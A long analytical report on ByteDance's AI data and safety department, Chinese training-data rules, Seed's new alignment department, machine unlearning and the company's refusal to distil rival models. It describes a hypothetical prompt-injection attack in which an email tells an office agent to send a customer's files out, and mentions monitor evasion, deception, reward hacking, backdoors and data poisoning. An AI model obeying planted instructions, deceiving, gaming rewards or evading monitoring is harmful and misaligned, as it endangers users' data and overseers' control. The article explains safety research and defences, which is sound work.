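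ByteDance could run the experiment, since its data teams already compete on the same problems. It could give two teams the same weakness to fix, with equal budgets and the same final test. A researcher would choose the data in one team and a data manager in the other. ByteDance would have to repeat this for many weaknesses, because the result of a single contest could depend on who was in each team. The company may already have some of the figures from its return-on-investment calculations, but it hasn't published any.

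## The view that it is a security and compliance department

A third view is that the department has real safety, security or compliance duties, which the August reports mostly left out. This would explain why ByteDance added *anquan* to the name instead of calling the department simply "AI data".

The backgrounds of the people involved give this view some support. The security and compliance staff whom Cheng lists at Global Data presumably joined the merged department, and both Fu and Wang had worked in trust and safety at TikTok. 字母榜 includes copyright, privacy and security among the problems a data team has to solve before a model can train on its data. Chinese regulators can also ask the provider of an AI service where its training data came from, so a department that buys data for all of ByteDance's models can hardly avoid compliance work.

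These facts don't show what kind of *anquan* the department does. The term covers work as different as a lawyer checking a film licence and a tester trying to make Doubao explain how to build a bomb.

### Four meanings of *anquan*

In AI, the word can refer to at least four jobs. The table shows how each could go wrong with the hypothetical batch of programming tasks described earlier.

| Meaning of *anquan* | Example of a failure |
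|---|---|
| Protecting data from theft | A departing employee copies the finished tasks and takes them to a competitor |
| Protecting training from tampering | Someone plants tasks that teach the model to leave a hidden weakness in certain programs |
| Keeping out unlawful content and personal data | The bug reports include customers' names and phone numbers |
| Preventing harmful model behaviour | The finished model helps a user write a virus |

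GB/T 45674, China's national standard for annotating training data, is meant to deal with a similar list of problems: theft, leaks, "poisoned" data and models that generate risky content.

Doing one of these jobs well doesn't guarantee the others. A company could guard its data perfectly and still have no right to use it, and a model trained only on lawful data could still help someone hack a bank.

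### What ByteDance's job advertisements describe

The best evidence is for the last meaning, preventing harmful behaviour, and it comes from ByteDance itself. *Model Safety Analyst*, an undated ByteDance advertisement for a job in Singapore that was online in September 2026, describes a team that tests Seed's language, image and audio models for risks. Its methods include red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. The team also gives the models "safety training" and researches safety policy. The advertisement refers to "the Seed and AI Data & Safety departments", so the name belongs to a whole department and not only to this team. ByteDance used the same description in an internship advertisement.

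The analyst would write guidelines for judging a model's answers, work out whether a problem came from training or from the product built on the model, and help produce new safety data. ByteDance warns applicants that they may see hate speech, violence, and material about self-harm or child safety. TikTok's moderators deal with much the same material, which is one reason to put someone from trust and safety in charge. The preferred degrees include law, philosophy and public policy, and technical skills are optional. The advertisement doesn't mention severe risks such as help with weapons.

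ByteDance was doing this work before it created the department. Its advertisement for the Seed Global Data team, online in November 2025, listed nearly the same duties. The safety testers therefore probably came to the department with Global Data, rather than being added in June 2026.

The name also predates the merger. A copy of ByteDance's job advertisement *Data Operations Analyst (AI Data & Safety)* was online in May 2026, the month before the merger began. This makes it more likely that Fu ran a smaller unit with that name, which ByteDance then enlarged and promoted. The advertisement also shows that ByteDance itself translates *anquan* as "safety", at least when it recruits in Singapore.

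However, this second advertisement is almost entirely about data. The analyst would manage annotation projects, deal with suppliers and check datasets for errors. Both advertisements open with the same paragraph about improving Seed's models "across the data lifecycle", but only the advertisements for safety jobs add a passage about risk. The department therefore probably has a safety team within a much larger data operation.

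The other three meanings have weaker support. The compliance staff at Global Data and 字母榜's remarks suggest that the department keeps out unlawful content and personal data. The safety team also works on compliance with "global and regional standards". Little suggests that the department protects data from theft, beyond the word "security" in 36Kr's description of Global Data. No report mentions protecting training from tampering among its duties.

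### What Chinese law requires

The department has no official description, but Chinese law gives some idea of what a training-data department has to do. Interim measures on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they cover Doubao but not its overseas version, Dola.

Article 7 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* covers training data. In the English version from ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources and respect other people's intellectual property. They need consent to use personal information, unless another law allows it, and must take effective measures to improve data quality, including accuracy and diversity. Data quality is therefore partly a legal duty in China, and the quality checks that 36Kr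 reported could also be compliance work.

Under Article 19, which covers inspections, providers must explain the source, scale and type of their training data, and their labelling rules, if regulators ask, according to *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023), by the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. At ByteDance, the people best able to answer would be those who bought the data and wrote the rules for annotators.

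The final measures are softer than the April 2023 draft, which would have made providers responsible for the legitimacy of their data sources. The government removed that wording (Library of Congress, 2023), but the change may matter little in practice because Article 7 still requires lawful sources. The government also dropped a provision for fining companies that ignore an order to correct violations, although the authorities can still punish violations and, in some cases, investigate them as crimes.

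Laws on unfair competition, copyright, personal information and cybersecurity also apply, according to *AI 纠纷解决（二）* by 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. They warn that scraping a public platform without permission may be unfair competition if the result largely replaces the platform's own service. They also think copying protected works onto a server for training is quite likely to infringe copyright. A buyer who misjudges the rights to a dataset could therefore cause legal trouble for every model trained on it.

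### The three national standards

The figures for how clean the data must be are in three national standards, not in the measures themselves. The government issued the standards on 25 April 2025, and they took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45654 covers generative AI services as a whole, GB/T 45652 covers training data, and GB/T 45674 covers annotation. The "T" means that a standard is recommended, not compulsory. But GB/T 45654 was written partly to support the registration of AI services, so a company that wants to launch one has good reason to follow it.

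The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, translated GB/T 45654 into English as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026). The Chinese drafters used "security" in their English title, but CSET mostly translates *anquan* as "safety" because the standard is mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly.

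These are the main thresholds:

| Stage | Threshold | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a source | Reject it if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45652 |
| Mixing sources | At least two for each type of data, each supplying at least 1% | GB/T 45652 |
| Checking by hand | Sample at least 4,000 items; at least 96% must pass | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45652 |
| Checking by software | Sample at least 10% of the data; at least 98% must pass | GB/T 45654, GB/T 45652 |
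| Annotating for safety | At least 3% of annotations, and 200 for each risk (both only advised) | GB/T 45674 |
| Checking safety annotations | Discard the batch if more than 5% fail | GB/T 45674 |
| Testing the model's output | At least 90% must be free of the listed risks | GB/T 45654 |

"Illegal and unhealthy" content means anything on a list of 29 risks. The list includes violent or obscene material, nine kinds of discrimination, copyright infringement and violations of privacy. It also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image. CSET points out in its introduction to a draft of GB/T 45652, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, that safety in this sense includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. A Chinese data team that keeps unlawful content out is therefore also doing political censorship.

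For the manual check, both standards require a sample of at least 4,000 items and a pass rate of at least 96%. In a sample of exactly 4,000, at most 160 items can fail.

A random sample of 4,000 items is fairly reliable. If 4.5% of the whole dataset were bad, the sample would contain 180 bad items on average, and the dataset would pass only about 7% of the time. If 3.5% were bad, the dataset would wrongly fail about 4% of the time. Checking that many items is also little work for a company with as many data evaluators as ByteDance.

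The software check requires a higher pass rate than the human check but isn't necessarily stricter, because keyword lists and classifiers miss things that people notice. For a dataset of a million video clips, the company would have to run the software check on at least 100,000, and could accept 2,000 failures in a sample of that size. A dataset could easily contain 3% bad items by human judgement but only 1% by the software check, and it would pass both tests.

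The source limit isn't enough by itself either. A supplier with 4.8% bad clips is under the 5% limit, but a dataset drawn entirely from such suppliers would probably fail the manual check. The standards therefore also require companies to filter all their data before training.

GB/T 45654 also requires companies that buy data to have a valid contract and to get commitments from the seller about the data's source, quality and safety, with evidence. If the seller can't provide these, the buyer mustn't use the data. GB/T 45652 requires detailed records. For AI-generated data used in post-training, for example, developers must record which company's service produced it, which version and when. Developers who train on foreign data must mix it with a "reasonable" proportion of domestic data, though the standard doesn't define "reasonable".

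The annotation standard GB/T 45674 separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to respond safely. In one example of safety annotation, a user asks how to download pirated software, and the sample answer refuses, explains that this is illegal and suggests free alternatives. The advice is to have at least 200 safety annotations for each risk, and for safety annotations to make up at least 3% of the dataset. The full list for model output has 31 risks, so the first minimum comes to 6,200 safety annotations. The 3% minimum is higher than that only if the dataset has more than about 207,000 annotations.

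The standards have fewer figures for theft and tampering. Under GB/T 45652, developers must encrypt data when they transfer it and label each training batch so that they can trace its contents, but checking for poisoned data is only a recommendation. GB/T 45654 requires regular checks of the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. A company could therefore follow both standards without checking its data for poison, as long as it checked the finished model for backdoors, one possible effect of poisoning.

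GB/T 45652 also recommends that companies set up a security team for training data and a department to supervise the work. Of the rules, this recommendation comes closest to explaining the name of ByteDance's department, but it is optional, and a company could follow it with a small team in its legal or security department. It would also be odd for the main supplier of data to supervise itself, since pressure to deliver gives it a reason to be lenient.

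The standards are good evidence that the department does some compliance work. They include legal checks in choosing sources, buying, annotating, cleaning and evaluating, which are nearly the same steps that 36Kr reported as the department's duties. A reviewer can check a clip for blurriness and legality at the same time. But the same would be true at any large data supplier in China, so the standards don't show that compliance is the department's main purpose.

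### The 2024 interference case

ByteDance has a particular reason to worry about tampering. In October 2024 it said that an intern had maliciously interfered with the training of a model that summer, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). The company said the interference hadn't affected its online services or any other commercial project. There were rumours that the incident had involved more than 8,000 GPUs (the chips used for training) and cost millions of dollars, but the company called them exaggerated. TechNode saw the incident as a sign of poor security management in ByteDance's training work.

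In a notice to all staff that November, ByteDance said the intern was unhappy with how the team allocated resources, and had written and altered code to attack a research project's training jobs in June and July 2024. 凤凰网科技 described the notice in July 2026. The company then sued the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court, Insurance Journal (2024) reported, citing an article in the state-owned Legal Weekly. It also asked for a public apology.

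The court awarded much less, ordering the former intern to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and forfeit all wages from the internship, according to 凤凰网's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026). The article relays a report by Bloomberg, whose journalists saw the ruling. 凤凰网 reported on 13 October 2026 that ByteDance's appeal was under way, so this may not be the final outcome.

The two sides still disagree about how much damage the interference did. The former intern has admitted to stopping a colleague's programs and has apologised, but told a podcast that it happened about five times in roughly ten days, DoNews reported. People who worked on the affected projects say the disruption lasted four months.

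Chinese media often call the case "poisoning", but GB/T 45652 uses the word more narrowly, for an attacker adding bad data to make a model worse in general or give wrong answers to particular inputs. ByteDance's complaint was about code, so screening the training data wouldn't have caught the problem. Tighter access rules and better monitoring of training jobs might have. The affected team also belonged to ByteDance's commercial technology business, not to Seed. The case explains why the company might want someone to protect training from tampering, but the engineers who run its training systems are a more obvious choice than a data department.

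### The weakness of this view

The August reports give this view little direct support. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists only duties related to data supply and quality, despite the word "safety" in its title. If security or compliance were the department's main purpose, 36Kr's several sources would probably have mentioned it.

ByteDance's job advertisements show that the department has a safety team with real duties, but not how large the team is or whether Seed, the separate department that trains the models, has to act on its findings. Recruiters tend to make jobs sound important. ByteDance hasn't published a charter for the department, or any document that makes it responsible for protecting data from theft, protecting training from tampering, or making sure that the whole company follows the rules on training data. The only *anquan*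 duty that ByteDance has clearly described is testing and improving the behaviour of Seed's models.

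## The view that model safety belongs inside the research lab

In October 2026 Seed created its own department for making models safe, although the AI data and safety department already had a team testing Seed's models. The new department is called Seed Model-Alignment & Preparedness, or the Seed alignment department for short. "Preparedness" means testing for and guarding against severe risks from more capable models. The move reflects the view that safety work should happen among the researchers who train the models rather than in a separate data or compliance department.

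### What Seed announced

The Paper (澎湃新闻), a state-backed newspaper, reported on an internal Seed email on 13 October. *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* (杨, 2026) relayed that Yan Lin would lead the department and report to Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed. The Responsible AI team and some members of the Chat team would move into the department.

As in August, much of the coverage is based on one report. TechNode's *ByteDance’s Seed AI lab creates dedicated model safety and alignment department* (2026), for example, also credits The Paper. But this time ByteDance commented quickly, and Caixin's *字节跳动单独设立大模型安全部门 把控智能体风险* (2026), published the same day, cites the company's own explanation of the department's purpose.

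On 14 October Seed advertised for ten researchers to work in Beijing, Shanghai or San Jose, California. According to 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026), Seed promised the team resources to match those for research on its most advanced models. AsiaOne reports that these resources include computing capacity. The promise matters because testing a new way to train a safe model takes the same scarce chips as trying to train a more capable one.

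Seed gave no figures, though, and "comparable" could mean several things. Suppose a model team has 200 people and 20,000 chips, and the safety team has 20 people (invented numbers). The safety team would get 2,000 chips if resources were equal per person and 20,000 if they were equal in total.

In an undated advertisement for a researcher in the department, ByteDance offers a base salary of $254,400 to $588,000 a year, plus possible bonuses and shares. Applicants need research or engineering experience in machine learning and must be able to run their own experiments.

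The department's initial size is unclear. In *字节Seed单设安全部门*, an analysis on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, 郑 notes that ByteDance hasn't disclosed how many people came from each team or how they divide the work. 郑 suggests that combining the teams was meant to shorten the path between testing a model, training it and releasing it in a product.

### What the department does

The announced duties are writing specifications for how models should behave, evaluating their safety, alignment training, building protective systems and monitoring risks. Seed particularly wants to make agents safer. Agents are models that carry out tasks with tools, for instance by editing files or running code, instead of only answering questions. The other stated priority is severe risks, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

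For example, a customer might ask an office agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction to send the customer's files to an outside address. This attack is called prompt injection. The specification might require the agent to treat text inside an email as information, never as instructions, and to get the customer's approval before sending files to anyone else.

Evaluators then plant similar instructions in 1,000 tasks, and the agent obeys 80 of them (all the numbers here are invented). Researchers train it in simulated offices, rewarding it for finishing the summary and penalising it for following the planted instruction. That reduces the failures to 10. But the researchers must also test it on 1,000 harmless tasks. If it now stops to ask for permission in 300 of them, it is safer, but few people will want to use it. ByteDance mentions this trade-off in its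 advertisement, where it asks for agents that check their authorisation and stop when necessary "without sacrificing useful autonomy".

A safeguard outside the model, such as a rule against sending files to unknown addresses, might stop eight of the remaining ten failures. Monitoring has to catch the other two, and researchers can turn each into a new test. ByteDance wants researchers to monitor the agent's actions, its written reasoning and the activity inside the model. It also wants them to measure how easily a model could evade the monitoring and how much the monitoring costs.

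According to 凤凰网's account of the recruitment post, Seed plans to look for better safety methods at every stage of training, including "mid-training", which comes between pre-training and post-training. It also plans to have models automatically attack and defend against one another. The post lists preparation for unknown risks as a separate line of work, with training methods that should still work in untested situations.

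CBRN risks need a different approach because a company can't wait to learn from a real failure. The researchers would work with specialists to measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and design safeguards before it can. ByteDance's advertisement puts cybersecurity in the same category. It also lists deception and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training without doing what the developers intended.

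### Seed's argument

Seed argues that as models become more capable and people use them in more complicated settings, safety and alignment not only prevent harm but also determine whether a company can deploy the models at scale. It therefore considers safety part of a model's quality and says the lab has to work on it during training, evaluation and deployment.

The argument depends heavily on agents. A chatbot's mistakes mostly stay in its answers, but, as 郑 explains, an agent's mistakes can affect anything its permissions cover. In June 2026 Seed released Seed2.1, which can handle files, use tools, and write and run code. It was soon available in Doubao, which had 382 million active users that month, according to the data company QuestMobile. Someone who lets a model draft a letter may not let it into their employer's computer systems. If customers don't trust an agent with valuable work,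 ByteDance can't charge them for that work, however capable the model is.

There are also technical reasons to do this work inside the lab. An outside team can filter a finished model's output, but filtering can't train an agent to recognise that it lacks permission. Later training can also weaken the effects of earlier safety training, so someone has to recheck the model whenever researchers change it. By the time a separate team finishes its report on one version, the lab might already be training the next. 字母榜 sees the same handover problem in data work.

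It also has the same weakness, because it shows that safety researchers should work closely with model researchers but doesn't show that they should report to the head of the lab. Two departments could share computers, code and early versions of a model. Having one boss makes this easier, but Wu's main job was to produce capable models, and Yan's team might find problems that slow that work. ByteDance hasn't said publicly whether the team could hold back a release, which is a separate question from who it reports to.

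The commercial argument works best for failures that customers notice. An agent that deletes the wrong files will lose customers, but a model that gives dangerous help to one user in ten million, or about 38 of 382 million users, could still be a great commercial success. Seed's work on CBRN risks therefore needs a different justification, such as preventing harm to people who never use its products. Seed presumably accepts one, since it made these risks one of the department's priorities, but the department may find this work harder to defend when it competes with a product launch.

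Regulation gives ByteDance another reason to invest in agent safety. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and other government bodies published guidance on agents. According to 郑, it requires that users can know about an agent's autonomous decisions and have the final say over them, and that agents don't act beyond their authorisation. It also calls for attack detection, permission management and third-party testing. Much of this overlaps with the Seed alignment department's duties, and researchers and engineers are needed to make agents comply with the rules lawyers write. 郑 cautions, however, that regulation alone doesn't explain the reorganisation.

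Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, sees the change as more than a routine merger of teams. In *字节跳动设立大模型安全与对齐部门 聚焦Agent安全与前沿风险*, a report in the financial newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), he says it turns alignment from a subsidiary function into an independent core department. The department is separate from Seed's other teams, but it isn't independent of Seed.

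### The Responsible AI team and unlearning

ByteDance Seed had safety researchers before October. Earlier in 2026, its website listed Responsible AI as one of eight research teams, alongside those for language models, vision, speech and robotics. A copy of a job advertisement for the team, *Research Scientist*, describes research on the safety and reliability of foundation models and agents, as well as work on products. The October change therefore gave existing work a higher rank and more staff.

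*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) presents a method, developed at ByteDance Research in San Jose, for making a language model forget bad behaviour. The paper doesn't mention the Responsible AI team, so it is evidence of the company's interest in the subject, but not necessarily of that team's work.

The usual way to align a model was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains it towards answers that people prefer. This takes a lot of computing, and people often have to write good answers. Yao and colleagues wanted to use only bad examples, which are cheaper to collect, through user complaints and red-teaming. Their aim was for the model to stop giving the bad answers, including to similar questions it hadn't seen, while answering ordinary questions as before.

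Their method reverses ordinary training. A model normally learns by reducing its "loss", a number that is high when the model considers the training text unlikely. If the model gives the next word a probability of 50%, the loss for that word is about 0.7, and if the probability is 1%, the loss is about 4.6. Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss. For a harmful answer, the researchers adjusted them in the opposite direction, which is called gradient ascent:

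new parameters = old parameters + λ × (gradient of the loss on the harmful answer)

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and λ sets the size of each step.

This was not enough when the researchers tried it on OPT-1.3B, a small open model. After about 200 batches of harmful examples, the loss on them had risen above 60, which means the model would practically never produce those exact answers. It still gave other harmful answers, presumably because a harmful answer can be worded in many ways. After about 1,000 batches, it responded to the harmful questions with only blank space. Its ordinary answers also got worse. In one failed run, it responded to a question about European languages by repeating the word "Answer".

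The full method therefore combines three losses, each with its own weight:

total loss = ε₁ × forgetting + ε₂ × random answers + ε₃ × normal behaviour

- The forgetting loss is the ordinary loss on the harmful answers with a minus sign, so that reducing it makes those answers less likely.
- The random-answer loss trains the model to respond to a harmful question with an unrelated answer, which helps to break the link between the question and the original response.
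- The normal-behaviour loss measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary text have moved from the original model's, and discourages it from changing them.

If ε₃ is too small, the model may forget how to write. If it is too large, the model may keep its harmful habits.

Yao and colleagues tested unlearning on harmful answers, copyrighted text and factual errors, and considered it successful on all three. They also report better alignment than RLHF with only 2% of the computing time. But the two methods have different goals. Unlearning uses only bad examples, which can't teach a model what a good answer looks like, so the researchers accepted nonsense or unrelated responses as long as they weren't harmful. That falls short for someone who asks about suicide and needs a helpful answer. The researchers defend this choice for developers with little money, arguing that one terrible answer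 can destroy trust built by hundreds of good ones.

Later research has been less optimistic about unlearning. Zhang, Lin, Bai and Mei (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, found that gradient ascent tends to end in "catastrophic collapse", where the model loses its general abilities, and proposed a gentler loss function. Łucki and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested a different, newer method. By training the model on ten unrelated examples, they recovered most of the dangerous abilities the method was supposed to have removed. Unlearning may therefore hide knowledge without erasing it, which is a serious problem if an attacker can retrain the model, but less so if the company keeps the model on its own servers and controls further training.

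The 2023 method also complicates the case for putting all safety work in the lab. Only people who can retrain the model can use it, but the harmful examples it uses can come from moderators, testers or users. Yao and colleagues say that unlearning is especially effective when developers know which training samples caused the problem. The department that bought and labelled the data may have the best records of those samples.

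### The two departments compared

The August department handles far more data, while the October department has a more detailed brief for model safety. But ByteDance's job advertisements show that the two overlap.

| | AI data and safety department | Seed alignment department |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Top-level, equal to Seed when reported | Inside Seed |
| Head | Wang Yinglei | Yan Lin |
| Reporting line | Not reported in August; "Adam Wang", very likely the same person, reported to Liang Rubo from December | Wu Yonghui, as of October |
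| Duties in press reports | Finding, making and cleaning data; setting standards; testing quality | Model specifications, safety evaluation, alignment training, protective systems, monitoring |
| Safety duties in job advertisements | Red-teaming, safety training, safety policy | Training safe agents, testing for CBRN and cyber risks, automated attacks, monitoring |
| Original source | Unnamed people who spoke to 36Kr | Internal email reported by The Paper |
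| Confirmation by ByteDance | No known statement about the August report, but the name appears in job advertisements | Seed's recruitment post and job advertisements |

Both departments test models by attacking them and work on safety training. The first department inherited this work from Global Data, which had advertised for it in ByteDance's *Senior Model Safety Analyst* job listing.

The AI data and safety department may write guidelines for human reviewers, organise large numbers of judgements and supply examples, while the Seed alignment department invents training methods and studies the most dangerous capabilities. The job advertisements fit this division of labour. ByteDance lists the safety analyst's job in the AI data and safety department under "Global Operations" and wants someone who can manage projects, whereas the researcher's job requires hands-on experience of training models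 or building the systems around them.

But the two departments' work would overlap. The Seed researchers would also design training data, and the analysts would also propose new ways to evaluate models. If the analysts found that Doubao gave dangerous medical advice, either department could reasonably claim the job of fixing it. ByteDance hasn't explained who would decide.

### Was Seed the first in China?

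Yicai Global and AsiaOne cite The Paper for the claim that Seed is the first frontier AI lab in China with a standalone safety and alignment department, but Securities Times (证券时报) attributes the claim to ByteDance. The Paper may therefore have been repeating the company's description of itself rather than reporting its own survey of Chinese labs.

The claim also rests on a narrow definition of "frontier AI lab". According to the company, other Chinese model teams have mostly left safety and alignment to company-wide compliance systems. That leaves room for exceptions, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, is a plausible one. It trains large models and has a centre for safe and trustworthy AI. In 2025 it published a framework for managing severe risks, written with the consultancy Concordia AI, and tests of models for dangerous capabilities. Whether it disproves the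 claim depends on whether "frontier AI lab" includes a public institute whose models aren't among the main commercial competitors.

The claim is more plausible if limited to commercial labs, but it is hard to check because Chinese companies rarely publish their internal structure. If 36Kr's dates are right, ByteDance's new top-level department existed for about two months before the press found out, and a rival could have a safety department that nobody has reported. AsiaOne says more cautiously that Seed's announcement was a "rare public disclosure" of such work by a major Chinese AI developer.

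### Since October

The department doesn't appear to have announced any hires, papers or policies in the weeks after its launch. In mid-November ByteDance Seed was still advertising for ten researchers on its recruitment page. It may have hired some of them by then, since a company can leave an advertisement up until it fills the last job. Recruiting senior researchers and writing papers often take months.

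However, Seed has promised to cooperate openly with outside research institutions and to seek independent tests of its models. It could publish its behaviour specification or an outside evaluation before all ten researchers arrive. Liang's December reorganisation may also have changed who Yan reports to.

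## Does refusing distillation make such a department necessary?

36Kr's main explanation for ByteDance's heavy spending on data is that the company refuses to train its models on the outputs of other companies' models, which has little to do with safety. Cheng reports that ByteDance wants most of its models to be among the best in the world and doesn't believe distillation alone can achieve this, so it has to find or make more data itself. This explains why the company needs more data, but it is less clear why it needs a separate top-level department to supply it.

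### What Zhang and Liang said

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told Seed's staff that the company should "sacrifice some short-term gains for long-term goals", according to The Standard's *ByteDance founder tells staff to avoid AI distillation The Paper reports*. According to *字节讨论训超5万亿参数模型* by 陈 and 高 (2026), Zhang argued that distillation improves a model quickly but only copies what Anthropic's Claude can already do. He said a company that relies on it can get closer to Claude but will find it hard to overtake.

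Sources disagree about when he said this, but late July 2026 has more support. Cheng puts the meeting in late July, and 陈 and 高 wrote on 6 August that it took place two weeks before. 超聚焦 relays a 5 August report by The Information that it took place about a month before.

The chief executive, Liang Rubo, repeated the policy to all staff, saying that ByteDance would keep developing its own language models and accept being behind in the short term. Cheng dates this speech to 5 August, while National Business Daily gives 6 August. The later date is more likely, because Liang complained about a news report from "yesterday", probably The Information's, that attributed the policy to outside pressure.

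The Information's sources said that one reason for the policy was ByteDance's difficult history with the US government over TikTok. Liang called this explanation a wild guess. The Chinese outlet Guixinren also gave TikTok "almost zero" weight in the decision, according to Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern*. But Liang would have good reason to deny a political motive even if there were one, since the US Treasury Secretary had threatened Chinese companies with sanctions over distillation. The motive matters because ByteDance could drop a policy adopted to avoid sanctions once the threat ended, and it would then no longer need the extra data.

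Guixinren reports that Seed's researchers may still train new models on the outputs of ByteDance's own models, but not on those of competitors. Some researchers suggested a compromise of using only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, but Zhang rejected that too. TechNode (2026) cautions that the report of his speech didn't describe a companywide ban on every form of distillation.

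### How distillation works

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a strong model, the teacher, reads "The patient has a fever and a" and gives "cough" 60%, "rash" 30% and "headache" 10%. A weaker model, the student, gives them 40%, 20% and 40%. In the purest form of distillation, developers adjust the student to reduce this loss:

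loss = −Σ p(x) × log q(x)

Here p(x) is the teacher's probability for a token x, q(x) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. The loss in the example is 1.12. Its minimum is 0.90, when the student's probabilities are the same as the teacher's. Developers often flatten both sets of probabilities first, so that unlikely tokens have more influence on the result.

This method needs the teacher's probabilities, which developers can get by running an open-weight model themselves. The owners of closed models usually sell only the written answers. A student given only the word "cough" would have to see many such answers to learn that "rash" is half as likely. Developers therefore ask the teacher for a very large number of complete answers, preferably with the reasoning written out, and train the student on those.

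A lab that distils also needs a data team, though perhaps a smaller one. Distillation can save a lot of money. In the hypothetical programming batch from earlier, 2,000 tasks written by a supplier's programmers cost $300,000. If a rival's model could write them for $1 each (another invented price), they would cost $2,000. But the lab would still need people to find its own model's weaknesses, choose what to ask the rival's model, run the tests and remove duplicates.

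The formula also shows why a student may not outperform its teacher. The loss is lowest when the student copies the teacher exactly, including its mistakes and any unwanted traits. Labs can get around this limit. For example, if a teacher solves a type of programming task in 40% of its attempts, a lab could collect eight attempts at each task, keep only the solutions that pass the tests, and train the student on those. The student might then succeed more than 40% of the time, and reinforcement learning could improve it further.

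Zhang's argument is therefore a reasonable warning against relying on copying, but it doesn't rule out distillation as one part of training. According to Pekingnology, some of Seed's researchers proposed adding the outputs of leading American models to Seed's own training to improve its reasoning quickly.

Zhu Wenjia, one of Seed's managers and its former head, gave a better answer to those researchers in a talk on 3 December 2026, reported by Intelligent Emergence. He said that training on distilled data keeps a lab from knowing whether its own pre-training is any good. Suppose two pre-training methods would lead to scores of 60 and 68 after ordinary post-training, but both lead to 80 after training on a rival's answers (invented numbers). The lab has a better model but no longer knows which method to develop, and it doesn't know how the rival made a model that could write such answers.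 Zhu also predicted that distillation will become less useful as models do more of their reasoning in internal numbers that outsiders can't read.

### The 2023 episode

In December 2023 The Verge reported that ByteDance had used OpenAI's models throughout almost the entire development of its own foundation model, for both training and evaluation. This complicates 36Kr's statement that Seed refused distillation from the start. OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to develop competing models, and The Verge had seen internal messages in which employees discussed how to "whitewash" the evidence. OpenAI suspended ByteDance's account while it investigated, according to AI Business' *TikTok Parent Allegedly Used OpenAI’s API to Build Rival Models*.

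ByteDance replied that a few engineers had used OpenAI's service for a small experimental model that it never launched. It said it had stopped doing so in April 2023 and banned text generated by OpenAI's GPT models from its training data. It still used GPT to a limited extent for evaluation, and to power some products outside China.

According to both accounts, ByteDance used GPT to help train a model early in 2023. They differ on how important that model was and whether the practice stopped in April. Guixinren's later account supports the April date, but it resembles ByteDance's 2023 reply so closely that it may not be independent evidence.

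The policy seems to have become stricter in stages. Guixinren describes three major internal debates. The first followed DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, the second followed the arrival of more powerful chips at American labs around the end of that year, and the third followed the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Seed explicitly banned distilling open-weight models only after the third debate, which may explain why it could still use DeepSeek-R1's solutions for *Seed-Coder* in 2025.

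The dates also weaken the link between refusing distillation and the new department. According to 36Kr's sources, the merger of the data teams began in early June 2026, before Kimi K3's release and Zhang's speech. The older restrictions may have contributed to the merger, but the July decision can't have caused it.

### Zuckerberg's defence of distillation

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took a very different position on 10 August 2026, the day before the news of ByteDance's department. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he defends the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" and argues that the United States can't lead in open-source AI if it restricts distillation. The journalist Alex Heath reports that Zuckerberg told him he had added this argument late in the writing.

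As 字母榜 points out, Zuckerberg was discussing whether governments should restrict distillation, and Zhang whether ByteDance should use it. A person could consistently agree with both. But they seem to disagree about how much a short lead matters. Zuckerberg writes that companies copy innovations within months and that even a two-month lead is extremely valuable, while Zhang is willing to let Seed fall behind for longer than that.

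Each position suits the company that holds it. Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the Trump administration had promised to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models, and that Meta had struggled to keep up with its American rivals. A company that is behind has more to gain from being allowed to learn from the leaders. ByteDance is also behind in language models, so it gives up a real benefit by refusing to distil.

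A company can defend distillation and still want a great deal of other data, as Meta does. In 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that began by labelling data, and it has since started collecting its employees' keyboard and mouse activity to train models. These actions are more relevant to ByteDance's department than Meta's opinions on distillation.

### Data for a model with 10 trillion parameters

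ByteDance also needs more data because it plans a much larger model. 陈 and 高 reported that the company was discussing one with more than 5 trillion parameters. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *ByteDance Reportedly Targets Mega AI Model that Could Match Mythos Scale*, the Financial Times then reported that a model with up to 10 trillion was already in pre-training. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and industry estimates put Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 8 trillion. ByteDance hasn't confirmed the figure and, according to 超聚焦, would decide the final size only later in training.

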